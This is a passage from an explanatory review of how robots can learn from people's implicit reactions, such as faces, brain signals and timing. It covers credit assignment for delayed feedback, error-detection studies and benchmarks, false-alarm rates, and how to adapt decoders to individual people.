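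Engagement may also matter. Some participants told Santaniello and colleagues that watching the agent play Lunar Lander and Flappy Bird was "boring". A bored person may not care whether the bird hits a pipe, but the training label would still mark that moment as bad. Cui and colleagues used payment to avoid this mismatch between reaction and label, at least in their training data.

### Using an imperfect decoder to train a robot

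A decoder with an F1 score of 0.7 makes many errors but may still be good enough to speed up learning. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, using recordings from 21 people. They trained a simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it in the right place, using the recorded robot movements and decoded brain signals along with the task's ordinary reward.

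The researchers compared three uses of the decoder's output. They could adjust the reward for an action, the action's estimated long-term value (its Q-value), or its priority, which determines how often the learning algorithm goes back to that experience. In each case, they added a correction to the original number:

n = (x + c × μ) × β

Here x is the original reward, value or priority, c is the decoder's confidence in its prediction, μ is the typical value of x for actions in the predicted class, and β is a scaling factor. Suppose two actions both have an estimated value of −10, and the decoder labels one good and the other bad, each with a confidence of 0.7. If good actions typically have a value of −5 and bad ones −15, and β is 1, the new values are −13.5 and −20.5. Both values are lower than before, but the robot now prefers the action labelled good.

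Adjusting the Q-values worked best, adjusting the priorities helped a little, and adjusting the reward made little or no difference. Santaniello and colleagues think adjusting the Q-values worked best because they influence the policy most directly. When they added random errors to the decoder's output, the gains from adjusting Q-values shrank, so the improvement came from the decoded signal. The signal was most useful at the start of training and no longer helped once the robot succeeded in much more than 20% of its attempts.

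*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* reports an experiment in which a simulated robot arm had to pick up and place objects while avoiding obstacles. An arm that learned from decoded brain signals did significantly better than one with a sparse reward, which gives little feedback along the way, and about as well as one with a dense reward that the researchers wrote.

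The learning algorithms may explain the difference. Santaniello's robot used hindsight experience replay, which turns a failed attempt into a useful example by treating the place where the cube ended up as the goal. A robot that already learns much from its failures may gain less from extra reward. Cui's agent instead used decoded reactions to choose between complete reward functions.

In the brain-signal experiment, Santaniello and colleagues labelled an action as good if it was close to what an already trained policy would do. They acknowledge that the person watching may have judged it differently, a problem that payment was meant to fix. They also trained each decoder on data from all the available participants. Their result shows that noisy signals from people the decoder was trained on can help a robot learn a task that the researchers have already solved, but not that the robot can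 learn what a new person wants.

### Adding context and people's own ratings

Candon's dissertation, by contrast, uses people's nonverbal reactions to predict which agent behaviours they prefer, and adds information about the context of the interaction to make the predictions more accurate. This context could explain the Space Invaders player's upset face, which the EMPATHIC decoder would misread. But a model that learns what a lost ship means is hard to transfer to a sorting task, which has no ships.

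She also collected a database, REACT, that pairs recordings of people's reactions with the evaluative feedback they gave during two kinds of interaction. These labels come from the person instead of a payment scheme, so they can capture differences in taste. If one player likes a robot that stays close and another prefers it to keep its distance, no single payment rule would label both players' reactions correctly. But busy people give little explicit feedback, so the labels are sparse in the situations where implicit cues would be most useful.

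Qiping Zhang, co-lead author of the EMPATHIC paper, has since worked with Candon on a method that uses people's actions in a task, rather than their faces, as implicit feedback. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people make pizzas with a robot. The method assumes that people usually choose actions that suit their preferences, and that the same preferences apply to what the robot should do. Combining these actions with button presses improved the robot's estimates of those preferences in simulation, and the researchers saw a similar trend with real users. Task actions are not social cues, but a robot can observe them even when the person is looking at the pizza and has no expression.

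## Matching a reaction to the robot action that caused it

Suppose a person frowns while making a pizza with a robot. Two seconds ago the robot scattered too many olives, now it is reaching for the oven door, and her phone has just buzzed. Even if a decoder correctly reads the frown as displeasure, the robot still has to work out what she is displeased about. Deciding which action or event feedback refers to is called credit assignment.

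Reactions take time to appear, and by then the robot may be doing something else. They can also come early, if the person sees a mistake coming, or have nothing to do with the robot.

### Spreading credit over recent actions

Button presses also lag behind the robot's actions, so TAMER already has a way to handle the delay. In Tetris, Knox and Stone's agent made less than one move a second, which gave trainers time to judge each move before the next. The simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label individual actions.

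For the car, Knox and Stone start with a probability density f(x) over the delay x between an action and the press that refers to it. The credit for a time step is the probability that the press was about that step, which is the share of the density that falls on it:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ

Here, step i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. The credits for all the recent steps add up to 1.

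Knox and Stone assumed that the car's trainers were equally likely to take any time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, since people can't respond in less than 0.2. The density is therefore 1/0.4 = 2.5 per second in that range and 0 elsewhere. If a trainer presses the disapproval key just as a time step ends, the last four steps get these credits:

| Time step | Seconds before the press | Credit |
|---|---|---|
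| Latest | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0 |
| Second latest | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 × 2.5 = 0.25 |
| Third latest | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 |
| Fourth latest | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 × 2.5 = 0.375 |

The agent compares the press with the average of its predictions for these steps, weighted by each step's credit. If it predicted feedback of 0.4 for the second most recent step and 0.2 for each of the two before it, the average is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.2 = 0.25. If the press counts as −1, the error is −1.25, and the agent corrects its model for each step in proportion to that step's credit.

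Perhaps only one of those three actions was bad. Knox and Stone assume that each press targets a single action, and they expect little harm when this is wrong because the credit is spread out anyway. The harmless actions around a bad one will usually vary, so over many presses the bad action should receive the most blame. But if a robot always closes its gripper just before lifting, the timing of a frown can't show whether the person disliked the grip or the lift.

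*Deep TAMER* uses a much wider window, from 0.2 to 4 seconds, and treats each recent action as a separate training example weighted by its credit. A wide window is more likely to contain the right action but gives that action less credit. With the car's short steps, each step inside the window would get only about 4% of the credit. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a review, calls the best density for assigning credit unclear and largely unexplored.

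### Feedback that comes late or stops

In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when the agent's assumption about feedback delay is wrong. They replaced the human trainer with a program to control the feedback exactly. As the agent moved around an 8-by-8 maze, the program gave +1 if a move brought it closer to the goal and −1 if not. The feedback arrived immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time, but the agent assumed that all three delays were equally likely.

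Even this inaccurate assumption is better than ignoring the delay. An agent that ignores the delay gives only 30% of the feedback to the right action and 60% to the one after it. If the agent instead spreads each signal evenly over the last three actions, the right action gets the largest share of the credit, averaging 33%, compared with 30% for the action before it and 23% for the one after it.

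DQN-TAMER also has a second source of information. Alongside TAMER's prediction of feedback, Ĥ(s, a), it learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the long-term reward from the task itself. It chooses the action with the highest value of:

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, but the agent multiplies α_h by 0.9999 at every step, so α_h falls to about 0.37 after 10,000 steps. The trainer has the most influence early on, when the agent has learned little from the task reward.

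When feedback arrived immediately, an ordinary agent that added it to the task reward learned faster than one that got no feedback. Delaying the feedback removed this advantage. Arakawa and colleagues also made feedback less frequent, which slowed every agent. Deep TAMER, which learns from feedback alone, did particularly badly with infrequent feedback, and it stopped improving when the feedback ended after 30 episodes. DQN-TAMER kept improving from the task reward. It did best overall in the maze and in a harder task in which a taxi had to pick up and deliver a passenger.

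These tests don't show how much the delay model helps by itself, because DQN-TAMER also differs from the ordinary agent in keeping feedback separate from task reward. The simulated trainer was easier to learn from than a person, since it never reacted early, got distracted or misjudged a move.

Arakawa and colleagues used a real person's facial expressions to teach a small wheeled robot to get through a physical maze. A camera captured the person's face, and software sorted the expressions into eight categories. Happiness counted as +1, while anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness counted as −1. The software got the sign wrong about 15% of the time.

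Arakawa and colleagues report that the robot still learned well, but they show this in a video and give no scores. DQN-TAMER can also learn from the task reward, so without a comparison robot it's hard to tell how much the facial expressions helped.

### How long people take to react

In the gesture annotations from Cui and colleagues' bus videos, frowns and nods typically began about 1.5 seconds after the loss or gain they went with. In a task with 150-millisecond steps, the action responsible would be about ten steps back, well outside the window that Knox and Stone used for the car. The longer delay is not very surprising, because someone watching a bus isn't preparing to react the way a trainer with a finger on a key is.

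Across all gestures, Cui and colleagues found that reactions were likely to occur between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. People who reacted early may have anticipated the event, since they could often see which object the bus was heading for. Some of these early reactions may instead have been late reactions to the previous event.

The researchers therefore ran an automated search that included decoder windows starting before the event, but the best window started at the event itself. Early reactions evidently didn't help this decoder enough to be worth including, though they may still carry information. With so little training data, extra frames also give a network more noise to memorise.

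If a robot acts once a second and waits 3.6 seconds for a reaction, it will have taken three more actions before it learns that the first was a mistake, and may have repeated it. It can still learn from the original action if it keeps a record of what it did, but the reaction comes too late to stop the mistake. If two events happen within the same few seconds, the robot may also count one frown against both.

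### Reactions before the event

TAMER and Deep TAMER assign no credit to an action that starts after the feedback. This is correct for some early reactions. Suppose a robot swings a glass towards the edge of a shelf, and its owner winces a second before the glass hits. TAMER would attribute the wince to the swing, which is what the robot should change. A decoder that uses only reactions after the collision would miss the start of the wince.

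How early people respond also depends on how the robot moves. In *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020), people used a joystick to give feedback to a robot that pointed at things. When the robot shifted its gaze before pointing, people started giving feedback during the gaze shift. When it didn't, they started halfway through the pointing movement on average. A delay density fitted to one version would have been wrong for the other, even though the task was the same.

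People's faces can also change before a failure happens. *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (2023) describes reactions that build up slowly when a failure is predictable, as when a robot rocks back and forth before it falls.

Parreira, Gowdru Lingaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Idea, Right?*, tested whether a program could detect from such reactions what people expected to happen. They showed participants 30 short videos of robots and humans attempting something, such as swinging on a rope towards a tree branch. Each video stopped before the outcome. Participants then said whether they thought it would end well or poorly, and watched the full version. Their webcams recorded their faces.

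The researchers analysed data from 29 people. Faces were mostly neutral when people expected a good outcome and more varied when they expected a bad one. Of 17 facial action units, 12 differed significantly in intensity. All 12, including the lip-corner movement of a smile, were stronger before an expected bad outcome.

These average differences were not enough to classify individual reactions well. Parreira and colleagues trained several neural networks on the last three seconds before each video stopped, and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. The best network of each type was right 51% to 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. When they kept only the 14 people who visibly reacted, accuracy rose to 58% to 60%.

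A robot could not rely on that improvement, because the researchers chose the 14 by looking through the recordings and left out about half of the participants. The labels are also people's predictions rather than the real outcomes, so a classifier that matched them perfectly would still get the outcome wrong whenever the person did. Some labels may not reflect the person's first reaction. In pilot tests, the researchers realised that someone might expect a jump from a high building to go badly but answer "well" because somebody had made the video available.

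Parreira, Spitale and colleagues (2026) turned the same recordings into a public benchmark in *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge*. They held back 180 clips from six people to test models trained on clips from the other 23 people. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random "poorly" clip above a random "well" clip, which is 0.5 for guessing. Their baseline, an image-recognition network adapted to the recordings, scored 0.564. Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat a baseline on at least one of the challenge's tracks, though the other tracks didn't test anticipation alone. Anticipation is useful in principle, but a robot that stopped whenever a model like the baseline predicted a bad outcome would often stop unnecessarily.

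### Reactions to something else

Timing doesn't help if the person isn't reacting to the robot. Cui and colleagues describe studying busy observers as a natural next step, because the robot would then have to infer which reactions are relevant. Even people who had agreed to watch videos for Parreira's study yawned, sneezed and looked away.

Irrelevant reactions make the relevant ones weaker evidence. The invented person from earlier frowns after 30% of a robot's bad actions and 10% of its good ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If her phone and her companions make her frown after another 20% of both good and bad actions, the rates become 50% and 30%, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. The robot can still learn from her, but it needs to see more frowns.

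One remedy is to ignore reactions that occur while the person is facing away from the robot. Suppose she faces the robot during 80% of the frowns it causes and 20% of the others. After filtering, the frown rates are 28% after bad actions and 12% after good ones, and the ratio recovers to about 2.3. The filter discards a fifth of the useful frowns, but the remaining frowns are more informative.

The filter could also throw out most of the useful reactions. Kraut and Johnston's bowlers did most of their smiling after turning to their friends, and people with company may well do the same when a robot drops something. It may be better to check whether the person was facing the robot when the event happened, and then accept a reaction in any direction for the next few seconds. The same check would help with missing reactions, because a person's failure to frown at a mistake she couldn't see isn't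 evidence that she approved.

Both filters depend on measuring attention well. Researchers sometimes use head direction as a substitute for gaze. *Anticipation through Head Pose Estimation* (2024), for example, explores whether head direction can help predict people's reaching movements. But Parreira and colleagues discarded both gaze and head pose because they varied too much with the position of people's webcams, whereas the position of a robot's own camera is known.

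*Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026) suggests that judging people's interest in a robot is hard. Humans and models predicted which people would interact with the robot, a task related to filtering reactions but not the same. Human judges averaged an F1 of 0.57, higher than every model trained on body pose. The best vision-language model also scored 0.57, using a single cropped image, and video didn't consistently help the larger models. Predicting that everyone would interact would have scored 0.40, since 25 of the 100 people in the human test interacted with the robot.

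A robot can also ask the person whether something is wrong. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2025) gives the example of someone who requests a blue pipe and gets a green one. When the system detects a possible error from the person's reaction, the robot asks, "Is everything going according to plan?" It starts to correct the mistake only after the person says no. Someone who was frowning at her phone could say yes, and the robot would carry on. But answering takes attention, and a robot that asked after every frown would be at least as demanding as one that used buttons for feedback.

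## Detecting robot mistakes from people's reactions

In much recent research, a decoder uses people's reactions to judge only whether a robot has just made a mistake, a narrower task than estimating how much reward its last action earned. That is enough for a robot to know when to ask "Is everything going according to plan?" Data for this task is also easier to collect, because researchers can program a robot to drop a box at a chosen moment and film people's faces as it falls.

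The robot can treat each alarm as a negative reward for its latest action, as a signal to stop, or as a prompt to ask the person. If the alarm is false, a negative reward can teach the robot to avoid something it did well, while a stop needlessly delays the work and a question needlessly takes up the person's attention.

### False alarms when mistakes are rare

If one in 50 of a robot's actions is a mistake, 1,000 actions will include 20 mistakes. A detector that catches 80% of mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of good actions will catch 16 of those 20, but it will also flag 98 of the 980 good actions. Only 16 of its 114 alarms, or about 14%, will be correct.

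By Bayes' rule, an alarm from the detector, which has a likelihood ratio of 8, raises the probability of a mistake from 2% to 14%. For half of its alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about 1.6% of good actions while still catching 80% of mistakes.

A robot that stopped at every alarm would stop 98 times unnecessarily, and one that asked the person about each alarm would interrupt them about once every nine actions. False alarms do less harm if the robot treats each alarm as a reward of −1. A mistake then gets −0.8 on average and a good action −0.1, so the robot still ranks good actions above mistakes. This works only if the false alarms are spread evenly over the good actions. If people react visibly whenever the robot does one particular thing well, the robot will learn to avoid doing it.

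The robot can make its alarms more reliable by combining them with other evidence. Suppose that when its gripper senses that an object may have slipped, one action in five is a mistake. The same detector would then be right in two out of three alarms. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023), a review, recommends supplementing task-specific models with social cues.

### Pasta boxes, pipes and recipes

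In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2022), 23 people moved a robot arm by hand to teach it to unpack pasta boxes from a crate. Their lessons had no effect because the researchers had already programmed the arm to place the first box correctly and drop the second. The experimenter stayed out of the room.

Their detector takes in 17 action units three times a second. A small neural network classifies each reading as error or no error, and the detector raises an alarm when enough readings in the last 3.67 seconds are classified as errors. This keeps a single twitch from setting it off. In tests on people outside its training data, it caught every drop with a typical delay of 3.25 seconds and raised 0.61 false alarms per trial.

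Those figures exclude four of the 23 participants, although a robot in ordinary use can't exclude people like them. Two showed no visible reaction to the drop, and the detector missed the error in both cases. The other two reacted every time the robot picked something up, and the detector raised two false alarms per trial for them.

With one drop per trial, about 62% of the alarms were right, far better than 14%. But the robot was dropping a box about once a minute, and there were roughly 30 false alarms an hour. If that false-alarm rate held for a robot that made one mistake an hour, only about 3% of the alarms would be right. The rate might fall as people got used to the robot, but a one-minute trial is too short to show by how much.

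Stiber and colleagues found that every false alarm came from a reaction to another robot action, such as placing an object correctly, or from relief when the robot worked again after an error. Their detector responds to large changes from a person's usual expression, and people's expressions also change when they are pleased. Using these false alarms as negative reward would be particularly harmful because it would punish the robot for succeeding.

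Frowns didn't help much either. The lowered brow was the only one of the 17 facial action units that didn't differ significantly between error moments and other moments.

The researchers then ran the same detector live while five new people taught the robot to sort pipes. It missed 27% of the errors, and the typical delay rose to about 6 seconds. It was slowest, at 8.5 seconds, when the robot failed to pick up an object that differed from the one in its lesson.

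*On Using Social Signals to Enable Flexible Error-Aware HRI* (Stiber, Taylor and Huang, 2023) added recordings of people who were busy with their own part of the task. Twelve people built tables from pipes that a robot handed them, and 33 followed recipes with ingredients from a robot. People reacted visibly to about 80% of the 126 errors in the old and new recordings. Smiling movements were stronger during errors than at other times.

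A larger network trained on all of these tasks missed 31% of the errors and raised 1.10 false alarms per trial. In the pipe-building task it missed 61%. The researchers noticed that participants often checked their instructions before reacting, which suggests that the participants weren't sure at first whether the robot was wrong. When the researchers trained the network only on the earlier demonstration recordings, it missed 45% of the errors in the two new tasks.

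The main advantage of reactions is speed. The table builders could also say "report error", which they did an average of 12.4 seconds after the error. Their first visible reaction came 7.6 seconds before that. A robot that noticed the reaction could use those seconds to pause before it made things worse.

### Tests on unfamiliar people

*The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, by Bremers, Parreira and colleagues, shows how much a detector's score can depend on whether its training data included the person being tested. Fifty-four people used their webcams to film themselves watching 46 short videos, 40 of which showed a person or machine failing. The researchers trained a neural network on single frames of the viewers' faces, labelled in three different ways.

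When the training and test frames came from the same people, F1 scores were between 90% and 95%. The researchers also tested on one held-out person at a time, for four people in all. Two of the three versions did no better than chance, and the third averaged 64%. As with the brain-signal decoders, near-copies of the training data may have inflated the high scores.

Even the high score would be less impressive if the robot rarely made mistakes. If one action in 50 were a mistake, a detector that correctly classified 95% of mistakes and 95% of good actions would be right in only 28% of its alarms. At 64% for both, it would be right in between 3% and 4% of them.

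The ERR@HRI challenges are competitions to build better detectors. The organisers provide data from recordings of people's reactions, publish a baseline model and test entries on people who aren't in the training data. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), the first, used 89 sessions in which a robot coach led 23 employees through positive psychology exercises at their workplace. The robot's mistakes included interrupting people and failing to respond. The baseline classified 71% of moments correctly, but mistakes took up 17% of the test time, so a model that never reported a mistake would have been right about 83% of the time. The baseline's F1 score, averaged over mistakes and other moments, was 0.54, and the organisers describe their results as slightly above chance.

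*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) used about 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant, both powered by large language models. Entrants received data on facial movements, head pose, tone of voice and transcribed speech, so their models were not limited to implicit cues. The challenge counted a detection as correct if any part of it fell within one second of the error.

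The published scores imply that the baseline caught 34 of 86 robot errors in the test sessions and raised 163 false alarms, about eight per session. A second task was to detect when people interrupted the robot to correct it. These interruptions were rarer than robot errors, and 8% of the alarms were correct, compared with 17% for errors.

The 2026 challenge, run by Parreira and colleagues, included the bystander recordings. Its baseline flagged 259 of the 283 reactions to failures, but also 39 of the 43 reactions to videos without a failure. Its alarms were correct 87% of the time, but 87% of the reactions were to failures, so an alarm added almost no information. If a robot made one mistake in every 50 actions, about 2% of the same detector's alarms would be correct, the same as if it flagged actions at random.

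| Test | Mistakes caught | False alarms | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiber and colleagues, pasta boxes | All | 0.61 per trial | 62% |
| Stiber and colleagues, all tasks | 69% | 1.10 per trial | 39% |
| Cao and colleagues, robot errors | 34 of 86 | 163 | 17% |
| Cao and colleagues, user corrections | 9 of 31 | 97 | 8% |
| Parreira and colleagues, bystanders | 259 of 283 | 39 | 87% |

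The last column is calculated from the published scores, assuming one error per trial in the first two rows. Its values depend on both how good the detector is and how often the robot failed, so the least informative detector has the highest value.

These are the organisers' baselines. Two teams beat them in 2025, as did some entrants in 2026. The organisers' papers don't give the winning scores, so it's unclear from them whether the improvements were large enough to make a practical difference in a working robot.

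Better sensors may help. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) filmed people's faces from below with a camera worn around the neck. A model reconstructed their expressions and head movements from this view, and a detector using these reconstructions outperformed detectors based on OpenFace or ordinary video. This detector also worked best on people it had been trained on, and visitors are unlikely to wear a neck camera.

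### A coffee robot in a university hallway

The people in these studies had agreed to watch a video or work with a robot, and had little else to look at. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and let anyone who consented to being filmed order a drink. They collected 39 interactions with 49 people. Thirteen involved groups of two to seven, and seven people came back at least once.

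The robot sometimes left out the capsule or the cup, failed to press the brew button or failed to grab the finished drink. The researchers had programmed these errors, and the robot corrected them itself. It also made unplanned errors that it couldn't correct. People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, which is at least as reliable as in the laboratory. But they also reacted to much else:

| Behaviour | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
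|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Talking | 49% | 54% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Filming the robot | 7% | 44% |
| Using a phone | 5% | 38% |

The two columns don't give likelihood ratios, because people had far more time to smile outside errors. An initial reaction to an error lasted about 9 seconds, and an interaction lasted about 5 minutes. Smiles may have been more frequent per second when the robot failed. Still, most interactions contained smiles unrelated to errors, and a detector would have to ignore all of them.

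Grimacing and helping are much more specific. A detector that responded only to those two reactions would have raised no false alarms in this hallway and caught between 44% and 65% of the errors, depending on how often the two occurred together. The sample is small, though, and nobody has tested such a detector. Most of its detections would come from hand movements, which a detector limited to facial action units can't use.

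People took 18.8 seconds on average to react after an error became visible, compared with half a second in the pasta-box study. The standard deviation was 37 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average. A robot can take many actions in 19 seconds, which makes it harder to tell which one caused the reaction.

A related problem arose when the robot didn't fix an error immediately. In 14 of 22 such cases, people reacted again as the consequences unfolded, usually more explicitly. Once, the robot dropped a capsule on the floor, then mimed putting it in the machine, closed the lid and brewed a cup of hot water. The reactions went from "Oh no" when the capsule fell to an explanation that the machine wouldn't brew without one. A detector would raise an alarm when the robot closed the lid, although that would have been the right action if the capsule had been in the machine.

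Thirteen interactions contained more than one error. In nine, people stepped in to help, and in six, they disengaged by walking away or looking at their phones. Helping sometimes created new errors because the robot couldn't recognise what the person had done.

Earlier errors also changed how people reacted to success. Three of the seven returning customers reacted when the robot got something right that it had previously got wrong. One said "oh it worked this time", and another leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up. A detector that responds to any large change in the face would classify these reactions as responses to a mistake, as one did with the relieved participants in the pasta-box study. A robot could reduce these false alarms by recording where it had failed with each person.

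Groups gave the robot more evidence of every kind than lone customers did. Every member of every group reacted to errors, but not every lone customer did. Groups spoke about 69 sentences per interaction, compared with 3 for lone customers. Per minute, groups spoke 2.8 sentences that gave the robot new information and 4.2 that were irrelevant to it, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for lone customers. A microphone therefore picks up far more useful speech from a group, but a smaller share of the speech is useful.

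The researchers suggest giving more weight to reactions that several people share. That would filter out one person's smile at a phone message, but it might not filter out reactions to a joke, since people in groups also react to one another.

Stiber, Khan and colleagues didn't run a detector in the hallway, so their study doesn't show how well a laboratory-trained one would work there. The 2022 detector would probably do worse there than in the laboratory because, like Cui's decoder, it learned from people with few distractions. Researchers could add phones and companions to laboratory recordings, which might be cheaper than running a café.

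Several customers thought the robot had made a mistake when it gripped a cup tightly or took two cups, but the researchers had designed it to do both. These disagreements between people and the robot weren't detection failures. An engineer checking for malfunctions would call an alarm in these cases false, but a robot trying to learn what people want should treat it as correct.

### Severity and correction

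An alarm doesn't indicate how bad the mistake was. If every alarm counts as −1, a robot gets the same penalty for dropping a glass as for putting a spoon in the wrong drawer. The strength of a reaction might indicate severity, but Cui's participants made similar gestures after losing $1 and $5. Existing recordings offer few other clues. The five people who sorted pipes in the 2022 study rated all three kinds of error as moderately severe, with averages between 3.8 and 4.6 on a 7-point scale, so a model would have little variation in severity to learn from.

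An error detector doesn't distinguish between good actions. If a person is content with two ways of setting the table but prefers one, neither should set off the detector, so the robot can't learn from it which one she prefers. Error detection can keep a robot from repeating failures, but it can't replace a reward function.

The alarm also doesn't indicate what the robot should have done. If the robot has five possible grips and the first triggers an alarm, it still has to choose among the other four. The 2023 system avoided this problem by running a recovery sequence that the researchers had written in advance. This was feasible because the robot could make only two errors, picking the wrong pipe or failing to grasp one. The coffee robot, by contrast, made nine kinds of error, several of which could result in a cup of hot water.

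People sometimes explain what went wrong without being asked. One coffee customer said, "I think it didn't press hard enough so it didn't puncture the pod." Groups volunteered explanations like this for 96% of errors, because they were explaining the problem to one another. People on their own did so for only 15%, so a robot that works with one person will usually have to ask.

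## Differences between people and decoders fitted to one person

Stiber and colleagues left four people out of their pasta-box results. Two didn't visibly react to the drop and two reacted every time the robot picked something up, so no single sensitivity setting would have suited all four. Similarly, Cui and colleagues' decoder mostly failed on the same people whom human judges found hard to read.

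The same facial movement can also mean different things in different people. A robot can correct for someone whose expressions are slight by increasing its sensitivity, as long as she frowns when it makes mistakes, but someone who grins at mistakes needs a different decoder. Candon notes in *Towards Better Robot Learners* that what people want from a robot also varies, both between people and within one interaction.

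### Reactions over six games and six photographs

*REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) presents two datasets that show how people's reactions change within a session. For the first, 72 people each played six games of Space Invaders with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The person and the robot each defended one side of the screen, and the person pressed keys to give the robot feedback.

In games 1 and 2, the robot stayed on its own side. In games 3 and 4, it crossed over three times per game to help. In games 5 and 6, it crossed over only once, after it had destroyed all the enemies on its own side. The researchers used OpenFace 2.0 to measure the player's action units and added up their intensities to get one number for facial activity.

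Facial activity was significantly higher during every visit in games 3 and 4 than during the visits in games 5 and 6. It was also higher during the first visit of game 3 than during the third visit of game 4. Candon and colleagues conclude that people react differently to similar behaviour depending on when it happens in the interaction.

Fading novelty is a plausible explanation, but players may also have found the visits less surprising in the last two games because the robot came over only when it had nothing left to do on its own side. All players saw the robot's strategies in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of time from the effect of strategy. Comparing games 3 and 4 avoids most of this problem because the robot used the same strategy in both.

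For the second dataset, a robot called Shutter, which has a screen for a face and a camera on its head, took six photographs of each of 40 people. Before each photograph it performed four actions, such as telling a joke, asking the person to smile or turning its head away from them. Over the 24 actions, facial activity declined slightly but significantly, with a low correlation. Within each set of four actions, activity rose as the photograph approached. People usually smile for photographs, so part of that rise was probably unrelated to how well the robot was doing.

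A frown can stay just as informative as a person's reactions fade. The invented person frowns after 30% of bad actions and 10% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If she later frowns half as often at everything, the rates become 15% and 5%, and the ratio is still 3. If she instead gives up on the robot and stops reacting to its mistakes, both rates might be 10%, and a frown would no longer help distinguish bad actions from good ones.

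When half of the robot's actions are bad, she frowns after 10% of them in both cases. A robot that measured only how much her face moved couldn't tell the two cases apart. The sum of action units that Candon and colleagues used has the same limitation, because it counts smiles and scowls the same way.

### Pooled and person-specific decoders

A pooled decoder learns from many people at once, which can cancel out useful information. Suppose one person smiles mostly when a robot succeeds and another mostly when it makes a mistake:

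| Training data | Smiles after good actions | Smiles after bad actions | Likelihood ratio for a bad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who smiles at success | 40% | 10% | 0.25 |
| Person who smiles at mistakes | 10% | 40% | 4 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 25% | 25% | 1 |

If some people smile at gains and others at losses, each person's smiles are informative, but a decoder trained on everyone's data together can learn to ignore them. Cui and colleagues found that smiles didn't track the score. This mixture could be part of the reason, although the same result would arise if everyone smiled at both gains and losses.

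Decoders of brain signals and of bystanders' faces both performed poorly on unfamiliar people, which suggests that differences between people are common. Near-copies in the training data may have made these differences look larger than they are.

A decoder trained on one person avoids the mixing but has much less data. Suppose the person who smiles at mistakes labels five good actions and five bad ones. There is about a 21% chance that she smiles no more often after the bad actions than after the good ones, and the decoder would then miss her habit or learn the opposite. With twenty of each, the chance is under 2%.

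### Culture, age and tracking errors

A detector tuned to the older Dutch children in Shahid and colleagues' card-guessing game would probably trigger too often on the younger Pakistani children, who were more expressive. Changing its sensitivity could fix that, but it couldn't account for expressions that mean different things to different groups, such as the gasping face, which Trobriand islanders interpreted as a threat.

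Pooled decoders are often fitted to data from a narrow group of people. Most of Cui and colleagues' participants were young computer science students, and most of the people Shutter photographed were university students. The REACT files include demographic information, so other researchers can compare groups, though 40 people are too few to form many groups of useful size.

Parkinson's disease can reduce facial movement, and facial palsy can leave one side of the face still. A decoder trained on other people could wrongly classify that stillness as contentment. Fitting the decoder to someone with one of these conditions helps only if it also receives cues the person does give, such as head movements or tone of voice.

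The face tracker can create differences between people who react identically. Suppose two people each frown after 30% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. For one of them, the tracker detects 90% of frowns and wrongly reports a frown on 2% of calm faces. It therefore reports frowns after about 28% of bad actions and 11% of good ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6.

The other person has deep creases between his eyebrows. The tracker detects only 60% of his frowns and reports a frown on 15% of his calm faces. His reported rates are about 29% and 20%, a ratio of only 1.5. The robot would learn more slowly from him and raise almost twice as many false alarms. A researcher who looked only at the tracker's output might conclude that he was harder to read.

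### Neutral faces and fine-tuning

The simplest way to adapt to a person is to measure her face relative to its usual state. If x is the current intensity of an action unit, μ is her average for it and σ is its usual spread, the decoder uses:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose one person's brow-lowering score rests at 1.2, with a spread of 0.2, and rises to 1.8 when she frowns. Another person's score rests at 0.2, with a spread of 0.1, and rises to 0.5 when he frowns. Judged by raw scores, the first person would seem to be always frowning and the second never, but both frowns have a z-score of 3.

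This correction removes a constant tracking error, such as always scoring a heavy brow as slightly lowered. It can't recover frowns that the tracker misses, and it doesn't change what a frown means. The correction also depends on when the robot measures the average. If the robot keeps updating the average while a person scowls at it for an hour, it will start to treat the scowl as her neutral face.

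When a cue means something different for one person, the decoder needs some labeled data from that person. Fine-tuning continues training a pooled network on the new person's data, usually in small steps so that the network doesn't lose everything it learned from other people. A simple version with counts treats the pooled smile rate of 25% as though it came from ten good actions and ten bad ones, then adds the new person's own data.

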